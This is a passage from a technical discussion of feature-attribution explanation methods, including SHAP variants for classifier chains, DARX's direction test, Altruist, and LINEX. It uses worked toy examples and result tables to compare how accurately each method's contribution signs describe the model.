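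The procedure also needs a background for each computed parent. The published weight of +0.31 for the link from $c$ to $e$ matches a background in which $c$ is + half the time. But if all combinations of the original features are equally likely, $c$ is + five times out of eight, and the weight falls to +0.23. The sign stays the same here, but in other cases a change of background can reverse the sign of a SHAP contribution. A user of SDA-SHAP therefore has to decide at every stage whether the background should match what the earlier stages produce.

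### Why link signs do not multiply

Here $h$ counts against $c$ and $c$ counts for $e$, but $h$ does not count against $e$, because the second stage receives only the verdict on $c$, which stays at + when $h$ changes. A reader who sees the two links will probably conclude that $h$ does count against $e$, even though both links pass the direction test.

The same thing happens whenever a stage passes on a yes-or-no verdict, which is the more probable of two values. If a feature counts against the verdict, changing the feature makes the verdict more probable, so the verdict stays the same. Changing a feature with a correct negative link to the verdict therefore affects nothing further along that path, and changing one with a correct positive link can affect something only if the change is large enough to reverse the verdict. For example, changing $n$ lowers the probability of $c$ to 0.35, which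 reverses the verdict, and the probability of $e$ falls to 0.

With three or more values, multiplying the signs can even give the opposite of the true effect. Suppose a lender's first stage sorts applicants into three credit bands and its second stage, which sees only the band, computes the chance of approval. An applicant with a guarantor gets these invented probabilities:

| | Good | Fair | Poor | Band passed on |
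|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the guarantor | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | good |
| Without the guarantor | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | fair |

The guarantor counts against "good", because that band would be more probable without one. If "good" gives the best chance of approval, the link from the band to approval is positive. Multiplying the two signs suggests that the guarantor lowers this applicant's chance of approval. But losing the guarantor would move her from "good" to "fair", which would lower her chance of approval.

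Signs along a chain do multiply if each stage passes on its probability instead of its verdict. Qualitative probabilistic networks, which record only the sign of each influence, rely on this. Renooij and van der Gaag (2013), in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks*, give the identity behind it. For yes-or-no variables $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$,

$$\Pr(c\mid a) - \Pr(c\mid \bar a) = \bigl[\Pr(c\mid b)-\Pr(c\mid \bar b)\bigr]\cdot\bigl[\Pr(b\mid a)-\Pr(b\mid \bar a)\bigr]$$

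with the other parents of $B$ and $C$ held fixed. A bar means that the variable is false. The total effect is the product of the two link effects, so its sign is the product of their signs.

Suppose the toy chain worked this way and weighted the two possible values of $c$ by their probabilities. The probability of $e$ would be $0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.36$ for the original input and $1 \times 0.60 = 0.60$ after changing $h$. Having $h$ at + would then change the probability of $e$ by the product of the link effects, $-0.40 \times 0.60 = -0.24$, so the reader's conclusion about $h$ would be correct.

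A positive influence in these networks means that a higher value of one variable never makes a higher value of the next less likely, whatever the values of the next variable's other parents. The link from $d$ to $c$ is positive by this definition, because in the table of the first stage, $d$ at + sometimes raises the probability of $c$ and never lowers it. The plus sign from SDA-SHAP is thus correct for the link in general and wrong only for this input. According to *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (2012), signs that hold only for the present situation can also be propagated along links. So the mistake about $h$ comes from replacing a probability with a verdict, not from using local signs.

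Even with probabilities, signs may not determine a feature's overall effect if it reaches the output along two paths. Renooij and van der Gaag mark the sum of a positive and a negative influence with a question mark, because its sign depends on their sizes. The weather classifier contains such a conflict. With low wind, low temperature and low pressure, it predicts rain and no play. By the weak version of the direction test, the low temperature counts against rain and rain counts for "no play", so this path suggests a negative effect on "no play". The low temperature also counts directly for "no play". At low pressure, the classifier predicts rain at every temperature, so only the direct link has an effect here, but a reader could not tell this from the signs.

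The weather classifier also shows a problem with testing a stage in isolation. At high temperature it predicts rain whether the pressure is low or high, so the stage that predicts play never receives the combination of high temperature and no rain. SDA-SHAP would still query that stage about this combination if the background included it. The direction test for links also queries it, because the test flips the rain prediction while holding the temperature fixed. A sign can therefore be correct for a stage but describe a case that the complete model never produces.

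### Credit measured at the final output

Another approach assigns credit to links but measures all of it in the final output. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) does this for causal graphs, which describe how the model's inputs affect one another in the world as well as how they enter the model. It compares the input with a background case. Each link carries the value of one variable to the next. Until a link is switched on, the variable at its end is computed using the background value of the variable at its start.

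The calculation begins with every variable at its background value. It follows a path from a starting variable to the output, passing on the new values along the way, and credits the change in the output to each link on the path. It finishes one branch before turning to the next, then averages the credits over all possible orders of the branches. Wang and colleagues proved that this is the only method that satisfies their extension of Shapley's axioms. Credit is therefore conserved, so the credit on the links into an intermediate variable equals the credit on the links out of it.

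The main example in "Shapley Flow" is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its inputs are the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet, but it directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Interventional SHAP gives the season no credit. Asymmetric Shapley values, which respect the causal order, give the season all the credit, and causal Shapley values divide the credit between the season and the variables it affects. Shapley Flow shows the credit passing from the season through the other variables to the output.

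Wang and colleagues argue that giving the season a contribution of zero may mislead users, because changing the season would certainly affect the outcome. This is right if the weather and the sprinkler change along with the season. If only the season changes in the model's input, the output stays the same and zero is the correct contribution. Which case applies depends on whether the reader wants to know about the world or about the model, as in the dispute over conditional and interventional SHAP.

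This distinction affected the sign of age's contribution in their study of a survival model trained on health data from 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, interventional SHAP gave age a contribution of +0.1 towards earlier death, and asymmetric Shapley values gave +0.16. Conditional SHAP gave −0.26, as if being older were protective. Wang and colleagues traced the negative sign to orders in which the person's magnesium level comes before age. People with that level tended to be older than 40, so learning the actual age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow avoids these orders and separates the direct effect of age from its effect through blood pressure.

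But its results are only as reliable as the causal graph. Wang and colleagues said they based their graph on a limited understanding of the relationships, and called it an oversimplification. This is less of a problem for SDA-SHAP, because the builder of a classifier chain knows exactly how its stages connect.

For chains of models there is also DeepSHAP, which Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, designed partly for stages that belong to different institutions. A bank may feed a credit score into its own loan model, while the company that produces the score keeps its model secret. DeepSHAP works backwards from the final output. For one background case $x'$, let $\psi_g$ be the contribution of the score $g$ to the bank's output and $\phi_i$ the contribution of feature $i$ to the score. The contribution of feature $i$ to the bank's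 output is then

$$\psi_i = \phi_i\cdot\frac{\psi_g}{g(x)-g(x')}$$

or zero if the score is the same in both cases. Averaging over background cases gives the final values. SDA-SHAP stops at $\phi_i$, so its weights for the features stay on the scale of the score.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues discuss the toy chain, but it is small enough to work out by hand. With all sixteen inputs equally likely in the background, the three methods compare as follows:

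| Link | SDA-SHAP | Shapley Flow | DeepSHAP | Probability that $e$ is + after changing the start variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ to $c$ | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.60 (no change) |
| $h$ to $c$ | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.60 (no change) |
| $n$ to $c$ | +0.18 | +0.25 | +0.22 | 0 |
| $c$ to $e$ | +0.31 | +0.23 | +0.23 | 0 |
| $s$ to $e$ | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 1 |

The SDA-SHAP column is the published one, with $c$ at + half the time. Its weights into $c$ sum to about 0.04, but the weight out of $c$ is 0.31. These need not match, because the weights into $c$ are differences in the probability of $c$, while the weight out of it is a difference in the probability of $e$. Albini and colleagues similarly say that their weights express local influence, whereas those of Shapley Flow express a global flow. In the other two columns, the credit into $c$ equals the credit out of it, and the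 four features together account for the difference of 0.034 between the prediction and the average.

The global scale is more useful to an applicant or investor who cares about the final outcome. A reader could easily mistake a weight of −0.19 on the link from $h$ to $c$ for a substantial effect on the event, whereas DeepSHAP reduces it to −0.01. DeepSHAP gives a first-stage feature no credit when the background case has the same verdict on $c$ as the input. $h$ receives credit only from background cases in which $d$, $h$ and $n$ are all −.

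Yet changing $h$ alone or $d$ alone has no effect on the final output. Both global methods still give these features nonzero credit because they average over background cases that differ from the input in several features at once. Conservation does not prevent this, since it fixes only the total that passes through $c$. For a developer who wants to know what each stage does, the minus sign that SDA-SHAP puts on the link from $h$ to $c$ is correct and useful. The plus sign on the link from $d$ to $c$ is wrong about how changing $d$ in this input would affect either the next stage or the final output.

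## Keeping only contributions that pass the direction test

The wrong plus sign on the link from $d$ to $c$ is easy to detect, because changing $d$ leaves the probability of $c$ unchanged. If people read a sign as a claim about what would happen if the feature changed, an explanation method can test each claim on the model and show only the true ones. A small user study by Albini and colleagues gives some support to the assumption that people read signs this way. They apply this approach in the dialectically accurate relational explanation (DARX).

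### How DARX selects links

A DARX is a selection from the links in the structural description $SD$. Let $v_i$ be the value of the variable $V_i$ for the input $x$, whether the input supplies it or the classifier computes it. Let $x_{i\to v}$ be the same situation with $V_i$ set to $v$ and the other parents of the end variable unchanged. The positive and negative links are then

$$R_+=\{(V_i,V_j)\in SD : P(v_j\mid x_{i\to v})<P(v_j\mid x)\ \text{for every } v\neq v_i\}$$

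$$R_-=\{(V_i,V_j)\in SD : P(v_j\mid x_{i\to v})>P(v_j\mid x)\ \text{for every } v\neq v_i\}$$

A short procedure finds them:

1. Run the classifier on the input. Record the value of every variable and the probability of that value.
2. Take a variable that starts at least one link. For each of its other values, recompute the variables it links to, keeping their other parents at the recorded values.
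3. For each link, compare the new probabilities of the end variable's recorded value with the old one. If all of them are lower, the link is positive. If all of them are higher, it is negative. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining variables.

Step 1 takes one run of the classifier. A variable with $k$ possible values has $k-1$ alternatives, and each needs at most one more run. If one prediction takes time $t$ and $V_i$ has $k_i$ values, the total time is at most

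$$t\Bigl(1+\sum_i (k_i-1)\Bigr)\;\le\; t\sum_i k_i$$

Albini and colleagues give the right-hand side as a bound. For the toy classifier, which has six variables with two values each, the bound is twelve runs, though six are enough because $e$ starts no link. A model with 20 yes-or-no features linked directly to the outcome needs 21 runs, while exact SHAP needs the value function for over a million sets of features.

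DARX passes the relevance, direction and structure tests by definition, since it includes only links that pass them. Albini and colleagues present it as proof that a method can pass all three, and do not claim that it is an advance in explaining Bayesian networks.

The toy classifier shows how the selection depends on the input:

| Link | Every feature at + | $s$ and $d$ at +, $h$ and $n$ at − |
|---|---|---|
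| $d$ to $c$ | omitted | positive |
| $h$ to $c$ | negative | positive |
| $n$ to $c$ | positive | negative |
| $s$ to $e$ | negative | negative |
| $c$ to $e$ | positive | positive |

The probability of $c$ is 0.60 at both inputs. Changing $d$ lowers it to 0.35 at the second input but doesn't change it at the first, so the link appears only at the second.

Because link signs don't combine reliably along a path, a reader who cares only about the external event may be better off with a DARX that links every feature directly to $e$. At the first input, it has only two links, a positive one from $n$ and a negative one from $s$. This version also works for a black box.

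### What a DARX leaves out

A DARX shows the sign of each link's effect but not its size, so a link that changes a probability by 0.001 looks the same as one that changes it by 0.60. Explanations based on argumentation theory can include sizes. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022), for example, the arguments have strengths from which a reader can recover the predicted probability. DARX could also print the changes in probability, since it already computes them.

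But these changes would not add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. In the loan case, having the home lowers the applicant's probability of repayment by 0.10, and having the guarantor lowers it by 0.30. These effects sum to −0.40, but her probability is only 0.05 below the average of the four cells and 0.20 above that of an applicant with neither.

Her DARX would show both of her features counting against repayment, even though the software predicts that she will repay. Each sign is correct, but losing both the home and the guarantor would lower her probability to 0.40, and the software would then predict default. A sign in a DARX describes the effect of changing one feature alone, so a reader who combines two signs can reach a false conclusion. Conversely, DARX omits both features when either one would be enough to secure the outcome.

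DARX also drops every feature with a mixed effect, even if no other feature affects the prediction. The applicant with a temporary contract, whose probability depends only on her employment, would get an empty explanation. She could easily take it to mean that employment is irrelevant.

Continuous features have to be split into bands first, and the choice of bands can determine whether a feature appears. Suppose the probability of repayment rises steadily with income. With two bands, every applicant gets a sign for income, but with ten equally common bands, only applicants in the top and bottom bands get one, so DARX leaves income out of the explanation for the other 80%.

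Ties make this worse for models whose output changes in steps. Suppose a decision tree splits income only once, between the fifth and sixth of the ten bands, and so gives the same probability throughout each half. Every band then ties with four others, and DARX omits income for everyone, although crossing the split could change an applicant's probability greatly. Using two bands that meet at the split would restore the sign. Whoever sets up the explanation should therefore find out where the model's output changes and choose bands to match.

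### Testing the direction of a slope

For a numerical feature, a reader may only want to know whether a higher value would help, not whether the present value is better than every other. *Altruist* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022) presents a program of the same name that checks this reading. The program takes an explanation from LIME, SHAP or another method and tries to confirm each sign.

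For each feature, Altruist reads the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum from the training data. It draws a random amount from a bell curve with that standard deviation, then makes one copy of the input with the feature raised by this amount and another with it lowered. If a new value falls outside the training range, Altruist moves it back to the nearest end. It then queries the model and compares the response with the sign:

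| Contribution | Expected output when the feature rises | Expected output when the feature falls |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | higher | lower |
| Negative | lower | higher |
| Zero | about the same | about the same |

By default, "about the same" means a change of at most 0.01. A contribution is truthful if the model responds as expected both times, and otherwise untruthful. Altruist removes the untruthful contributions and can output a reason in words for each removal. Mollas and colleagues intend these reasons for use in a chatbot. Given several explanations of the same prediction, Altruist selects the one with the fewest untruthful contributions.

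Mollas and colleagues describe the alterations as small, but a draw from a normal distribution has an average absolute size of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a substantial change for many features. The test's result can also depend on which value is drawn.

In one of their examples, a support vector machine, a type of classifier, gave a banknote an 81.45% probability of being forged. LIME gave a negative contribution to the feature variance, a statistic of the banknote's image. Raising the variance from 0.38 to 0.74 increased the probability to 93.49%, and lowering it to 0.02 reduced the probability to 56.46%. The probability rose with the variance, so LIME gave the slope the wrong sign. Altruist would accept a plus sign, but the direction test would reject either sign, because one alternative value raised the probability and the other lowered it.

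So the two tests check different claims. If the probability of repayment rises steadily with income, Altruist accepts a plus sign for every applicant, while the direction test accepts a sign only at the extremes. Altruist's test is more useful for most numerical features. Features without an order, such as occupation, can't be raised or lowered, and Mollas and colleagues left these to future work. The direction test can be used on them.

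Albini and colleagues write that Altruist measures agreement with users' expectations, while descriptive accuracy concerns the model's internal behaviour. This distinction seems too sharp, because both tests turn a sign into a prediction about the model's output and then query the model to check it. Only the structure test examines the model's internals.

### How many contributions Altruist rejected

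Mollas and colleagues tried Altruist on three datasets: 1,372 banknotes with four features, 270 heart patients with 13, and a sample of 1,000 people from the Adult Census data, whose 14 original features became 80 after processing. They trained four kinds of model on each and explained the predictions with LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, a method that measures the effect of shuffling a feature's values. Averaged over the 36 combinations, 43.79% of contributions were untruthful. These are the figures for the simplest model and for the one with the most failures:

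| Dataset and model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance | Altruist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, logistic regression | 50% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Banknotes, random forest | 92% | 78% | 88% | 74% |
| Heart, logistic regression | 62% | 52% | 38% | 37% |
| Heart, random forest | 77% | 76% | 85% | 66% |
| Census, logistic regression | 19% | 24% | 17% | 14% |
| Census, random forest | 70% | 13% | 25% | 13% |

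A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so each feature has the same slope for all inputs. The model's own weights had no untruthful signs on any dataset, but 37% of SHAP's contributions for the banknotes failed the test. Many of these failures may come from how SHAP defines a contribution rather than from errors. SHAP can give a feature a minus sign when its value is low even though its slope is positive, as with the applicant whose income was below average, and Altruist counts that as untruthful.

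Mollas and colleagues know that SHAP does not assume a slope, but they argue that users read it as if it did. The rejection rates measure how often such users would be misled. However, the researchers had not yet tested their method with people.

Random forests average many decision trees, so their output changes in steps. An alteration that doesn't cross a step leaves the output unchanged, so any nonzero contribution counts as untruthful. This probably explains some of the high rates.

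Altruist's column is the lowest or joint lowest for every model, but this is weak evidence that it works. Altruist picks the explanation with the fewest untruthful contributions for each prediction, so its average can hardly be worse than that of any single method on the same measure. The size of its gain over the best single method is more informative, and this was never more than about ten percentage points.

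### Combining signs from several explanations

*Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2022), by the same researchers, introduces a method that chooses a contribution for each feature instead of choosing one explanation. The method collects the truthful contributions from all the explanations and ranks the features by how much the two alterations moved the output. Starting with the top feature, it picks the largest truthful contribution that does not exceed the size of the previous one. If no explanation has a truthful contribution for a feature, the method enters zero.

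The experiments applied the direction test to neural networks for four tasks: predicting the remaining life of engines from sensor readings, approving credit cards, finding hurricane damage in satellite images and identifying strokes from MRI reports. For text, the test removes a word, and for images it lightens and darkens a patch. The explanations came from LIME, two methods designed for neural networks (integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation) and a random baseline.

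The credit card model had 12 features. With the simpler of two networks, LIME had 6.49 untruthful contributions per explanation, the random baseline 5.59, integrated gradients 4.45 and the combined method 1.36. Across all tasks, the combined method had 63% fewer untruthful contributions than the explanations that went into it, and 54% fewer than their mean or median.

LIME was also worse than random for the engines, with 11.46 of 14 sensors untruthful, and for the satellite images. Random noise alone would not make a method worse than chance, so LIME's signs probably reflected something other than the slope. This is expected, because LIME by default compares the input's own band with all the others.

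The combined method is again scored by the same test it uses to select contributions. Every nonzero contribution has already passed that test, so if the alterations stay the same, the only possible failures are features that move the output but get a contribution of zero. For the credit card model, 1.36 features per explanation would wrongly appear irrelevant.

Mollas and colleagues varied the tolerance, the amount by which the output may deviate from the expected response before a contribution fails. For the MRI reports, which had about 48 words each, LIME had 22.9 untruthful words with no tolerance and 4.3 with a tolerance of 0.0001, so most of the failures involved negligible changes. The direction test has no tolerance, so DARX can drop a link because of a single tie and keep another whose effect is too small to matter. Requiring a minimum effect would remove the negligible links but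 add another setting.

### Checking an explanation or building one

Filtering an existing explanation has the advantage of keeping the sizes of the contributions, but it can break additivity. In the SHAP explanation for the toy classifier, $s$ and $n$ pass the direction test, with contributions of −0.195 and +0.255. These sum to 0.060, but the prediction is only 0.034 above the average. The sizes also don't measure the effect that the test checks. Changing $n$ alone lowers the probability of the event by 0.60, while its contribution of 0.255 comes from averaging over many inputs.

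A filter can only remove a contribution with the wrong sign, while DARX can correct the sign. In the loan case, a filter would remove the home's contribution of +0.025, and the explanation would no longer mention the home. DARX would include the home with a minus sign. The combined method of Mollas and colleagues can also supply the correct sign, but only if at least one of the explanations it draws on has it.

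The queries that check the sign of a LIME or SHAP contribution also show the correct sign, so only the contribution's size adds information. Someone who needs only the signs can skip LIME and SHAP and test the features directly.

### A related guarantee for image classifiers

Testing single features reveals little about how a model classifies an image, because an image has so many pixels and each means little alone. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, explain a classification through a debate between two trained agents. One agent argues for the classifier's first-ranked class and the other for its second. They take turns presenting visual features that the system learned during training.

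Each agent has its own learned classifier, $q$, which returns its confidence in the prediction given a set of features. When the other agent puts forward a feature $z$, and $F$ is the set of features already under consideration, the agent counts $z$ as support if

$$q(F\cup\{z\})-q(F)\ge 0$$

and as an attack if the difference is negative. The two agents may disagree about the same feature.

Kori and colleagues proved that these debates have dialectical monotonicity, which means that adding a supporting feature never lowers an agent's confidence and adding an attacking feature never raises it. The proof is short because the agent, like DARX, labels each feature as supporting or attacking after seeing its effect. The guarantee is weaker than the direction test in one respect, since a feature with no effect counts as support. A feature's label also depends on which features came earlier in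 the debate.

More importantly, the guarantee covers the agents' classifiers, not the image classifier that the debate is supposed to explain. Kori and colleagues trained the system to imitate that classifier and measured how often the features in a debate led to the same class. For a DenseNet-121 network, the rate was 99% on animal faces and 96% on human faces, compared with 54% and 59% for LIME. This is good evidence that the debates preserve the predicted class, but the experiments did not measure whether a supporting feature raises the original classifier's confidence.

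### Inputs that could not exist

Changing one feature alone can produce an impossible input. Suppose a lender's model uses age and years with the current employer, and an applicant is 50 and has worked for the same firm for 20 years. Changing only her age to 25 would mean she started the job at five. The model was not trained on any such case, so its output there may be arbitrary. That output alone can make a sign fail the direction test, because a sign fails if even one alternative moves the probability the wrong way.

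This objection also applies to LIME and interventional SHAP. Both query the model on combinations of values that may never occur together, and they often change several features at once. But an unrealistic case shifts their averages only a little, while it can remove a link from a DARX altogether.

One reply is to restrict the test to plausible values. With $A_i(x)$ for the set of plausible alternatives to feature $i$, a positive contribution passes if

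$$P(\omega\mid x_{i\to v})<P(\omega\mid x)\quad\text{for every } v\in A_i(x)$$

Any contribution that passes the full test also passes the restricted one. The set must contain at least one value, because otherwise both signs would pass. The restriction can turn a mixed effect into a clear one. If an applicant cannot get a permanent contract, the only alternative to her temporary contract is no contract, so a plus sign becomes correct.

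However, someone has to decide what is plausible, and the sign then depends on that decision as well as on the model. Simple rules may not exclude every implausible case. Altruist, for example, keeps each feature within its range in the training data, but an age of 25 is within that range, so it would still allow a 25-year-old applicant who started work at five.

Range limits can also cause errors. Mollas and colleagues ran their test on the weights of linear image models, where every sign should pass. The test wrongly rejected up to 1.29 of about 30 patches on average, and 0.21 with the default settings. In their example, a patch has three pixels with values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 and weights 0.2, 0.05 and −0.35. The average weight is negative, and brightening every pixel by 0.2 would lower the weighted sum by 0.02. But the third pixel cannot go above 1, so it gains only 0.1, and the sum rises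 by 0.015.

The other reply is to accept the impossible inputs, because the model's output for a 25-year-old with 20 years of service is a fact about the model even if no such person exists. This follows the reasoning of Janzing and colleagues, who wanted to explain what a program returns when somebody sets its inputs. It also fits with Albini and colleagues, who want explanations to describe how the model works and note that their relevance test ignores whether anyone could act on a change.

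That answer is useful to a developer, who may want to discover strange behaviour before a data error triggers it, but it serves the applicant poorly. If her age passes the test for every possible value and fails only for impossible ones, the full test leaves out a sign that would be correct for any change she could see. An explanation for her should use the restricted test and specify which values it covered.

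Changing age and years of service together would avoid the impossible combination without excluding any ages. But the sign of the change in the prediction would then apply to the pair, so it would not show which feature caused the change.

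## Requiring one direction throughout a neighbourhood

The direction test can compare an applicant with very different or even impossible versions of herself. An alternative is to look only at inputs close to hers, and to show a sign only if the feature acts in the same direction for all of them. On this view, a feature that raises the probability for one applicant and lowers it for a nearly identical one should get a small contribution or none.

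Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022; published at NeurIPS 2023) argue in *Locally Invariant Explanations* that it makes little sense to tell one person to increase her salary to get a loan and tell someone with a very similar profile to decrease his. Their method, LINEX, changes LIME's regression so that it tends to drop features whose contributions change direction between similar cases.

### How LINEX fits its coefficients

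LIME fits one linear model to all its variants, whereas LINEX divides the job among several models. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, which trains models to rely on relationships that hold in each of several datasets, or environments. A single loan application doesn't come with environments, so LINEX has to make them. It creates one neighbourhood, for example by adding random noise to the input, then draws $k$ samples from it with replacement and uses each sample as an environment.

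Each environment $E_i$ has its own coefficients $w_i$, which all start at zero. Dhurandhar and colleagues update them in turn:

1. Add up the current coefficients of the other environments to get $w_{-i}$.
2. Choose $w_i$ to fit what those coefficients leave unexplained in $E_i$:

$$\min_{w_i}\sum_{z\in E_i}\bigl(f(z)-w_{-i}\cdot z-w_i\cdot z\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w_{-i}+w_i\|_1\le t,\quad \|w_i\|_\infty\le\gamma$$

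3. After updating every environment, stop if no $w_i$ moved by $\varepsilon$ or more. Otherwise start another round.

The contributions are the sums of the environments' coefficients. The first bound limits the total size of these sums, which keeps the explanation short, as the lasso does in LIME. The second keeps every coefficient in each environment between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the largest coefficient that LIME finds in any single environment.

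They describe the procedure as a game in which each environment is a player. It ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no environment's fit would improve if only its own coefficients changed. Without $\gamma$, two environments with different slopes would keep correcting each other forever.

### Two features, followed through the updates

In an artificial example by Dhurandhar and colleagues, the output rises gently with a feature $y$. Along a second feature, $x$, it is flat at first, then rises steeply, then falls gradually. The input lies near the top of the steep part. Dhurandhar and colleagues made two environments, or sets of variants, around this input, one more widely spread than the other. Separate fits to the two environments give slopes of −0.033 and +0.084 for $x$, and +0.098 and +0.102 for $y$. A single fit to all the variants, as in LIME, gives +0.029 for $x$ and +0.095 for $y$.

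If the features vary independently, each can be followed separately. An update then sets an environment's coefficient to its own slope minus the other environment's coefficient, or to the nearest bound if the result is out of range. With $\gamma=0.102$, the largest of the four slopes, the rounds go like this:

| Round | $x$, first environment | $x$, second environment | $x$, sum | $y$, first environment | $y$, second environment | $y$, sum |
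|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.033 | +0.102 | +0.069 | +0.098 | +0.004 | +0.102 |
| 2 | −0.102 | +0.102 | 0 | +0.094 | +0.008 | +0.102 |
| 3 | −0.102 | +0.102 | 0 | +0.090 | +0.012 | +0.102 |
| 26 | −0.102 | +0.102 | 0 | −0.002 | +0.102 | +0.100 |
| 27 | −0.102 | +0.102 | 0 | −0.004 | +0.102 | +0.098 |

The two slopes for $x$ have opposite signs, so the coefficients move apart until both reach their bounds and cancel. For $y$, the second environment's coefficient grows by 0.004 a round until it reaches its bound in round 26. After that it can't raise the sum further, and the first environment brings it down to its own slope, the smaller of the two. Dhurandhar and colleagues report close values, 0 for $x$ and 0.093 for $y$.

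The stopping rule affects the result here. In round 3 no coefficient changes by more than 0.004, so with $\varepsilon=0.005$ the procedure would stop there and return 0.102 for $y$, the larger slope.

### The theorem and its limits

Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the slopes of feature $j$ in two environments when each is fitted separately and without bounds. Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that LINEX gives the feature the contribution

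$$w_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a_j \text{ and } b_j \text{ have opposite signs}\\ a_j & \text{if they agree in sign and } |a_j|\le|b_j|\\ b_j & \text{if they agree in sign and } |a_j|>|b_j|\end{cases}$$

The theorem assumes that the features vary independently within each environment. It also assumes $t\ge\gamma d$ for $d$ features, which makes the limit on the explanation's total size too loose to have any effect. Most explanations in the experiments could contain at most five features, so the theorem is only a guide to those results.

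The bound $\gamma$ must also be large enough. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that it must be at least the smaller slope, but half of that is enough because the two environments' coefficients are added together. Their check on one flower is consistent with this, since its contributions stayed the same as $\gamma$ fell from 0.329 to 0.165.

Adding environments weakens the guarantee. With an odd number of environments, the contribution is the median slope, so slopes of −0.03, +0.01 and +0.08 give a contribution of +0.01 even though their signs differ. With an even number, the contribution depends on the middle two slopes in the same way as in the theorem.

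A more serious limitation is how LINEX makes its environments. In the artificial example, the two environments covered different distances from the input, but in the main experiments both were random samples from the same neighbourhood. As the number of variants grows, the slopes in two such samples approach the same value, and LINEX then returns nearly the same slope as a single fit. It removes a feature whose slope is too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but can easily keep one whose effect changes direction nearby.

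Suppose the probability of repayment rises by 0.01 a year up to the age of fifty and falls by 0.01 a year afterwards. An applicant is 48, and the ages of her variants are spread evenly from 38 to 58. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of about +0.003. If the two environments were large random samples of these variants, both would give roughly that slope, and LINEX would keep age with a positive sign. If one environment held the variants under fifty and the other those over fifty, the slopes would be +0.01 and −0.01, and LINEX would drop age. Dhurandhar and colleagues mention clustering as a way to divide a neighbourhood, but leave the search for the best environments to future work.

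### Consistent signs and correct signs

To measure how well signs agree, Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced unidirectionality. Take $m$ explanations of the same input or of nearby ones, and count how many give feature $i$ a positive contribution ($p_i$) and how many a negative one ($n_i$). Unidirectionality is the average over the $d$ features of the gap between the two counts, as a share of $m$:

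$$\Upsilon=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|p_i-n_i|}{m}$$

The score is 1 if each feature keeps the same sign across all explanations, and 0 if every feature's signs are evenly split between positive and negative. It compares explanations only with each other, not with the model, so it can't detect a sign that is consistently wrong.

The original loan table shows how much this matters. Take all four possible applicants as the neighbourhood, and explain each prediction with LIME at its default width. To make the signs comparable, the coefficients below are all for having the home or the guarantor, and the effects are the changes in probability from having it, with the other feature fixed:

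| Applicant | LIME, home | Effect of home | LIME, guarantor | Effect of guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home and guarantor | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Guarantor only | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Home only | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Neither | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.05 | +0.30 |

LIME gives the home the same sign for all four applicants, so the home gets the highest possible score for unidirectionality, even though the sign is wrong for two of them. LIME's signs for the guarantor are correct for all four, but the guarantor scores 0 because two signs are positive and two are negative. An explanation with the correct sign for both features and all four applicants would have a unidirectionality of 0, the lowest possible score.

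Even if a neighbourhood method describes the model's slopes perfectly, it can give a different result from the direction test. In the age example, a fifty-year-old would have a lower probability at any other age, so a plus sign for her age passes the direction test. But the slope is positive below fifty and negative above it, so the neighbourhood has no single direction. A plus sign for a thirty-year-old holds throughout a small neighbourhood but fails the direction test, because being forty would raise her probability.

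Agreement has an advantage when it holds for the model's effects and not only for the explanations. If owning a home raised the probability for all four applicants, its sign would stay correct even if the guarantor changed too. A sign in a DARX is not guaranteed to stay correct under such a change.

### Results on five datasets

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LINEX, using two environments, on random forests for iris flowers and a survey of medical spending, neural networks for two sets of images, and a naive Bayes classifier for film reviews.

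They compared LINEX with LIME and with Smoothed LIME, which averages LIME's explanations over LINEX's environments. They also compared it with two methods that use more realistic neighbours: MeLIME, which generates them with a model of the data, and MAPLE, which selects them from the data. In each comparison, LINEX used the same neighbourhood as the other method. They considered SHAP a poor fit for this comparison and included it only in a supplement.

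Apart from unidirectionality, the main measures were:

- infidelity, the average absolute difference between the model's prediction for an input and that of the linear explanation;
- generalised infidelity, the same difference when the explanation comes from a neighbouring input;
- coefficient inconsistency, the total absolute difference between the contributions for neighbouring inputs.

Lower is better for all three.

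| Data and neighbours | Method | Infidelity | Generalised infidelity | Coefficient inconsistency | Unidirectionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 | 0.319 | 0.646 |
| | Smoothed LIME | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.704 |
| | LINEX | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.802 |
| Medical survey, random | LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.005 | 0.981 |
| | LINEX | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.003 | 0.979 |
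| Medical survey, selected | MAPLE | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.957 |
| | LINEX | 0.098 | 0.094 | 0.007 | 0.950 |
| Fashion images, generated | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 | 0.007 | 0.769 |
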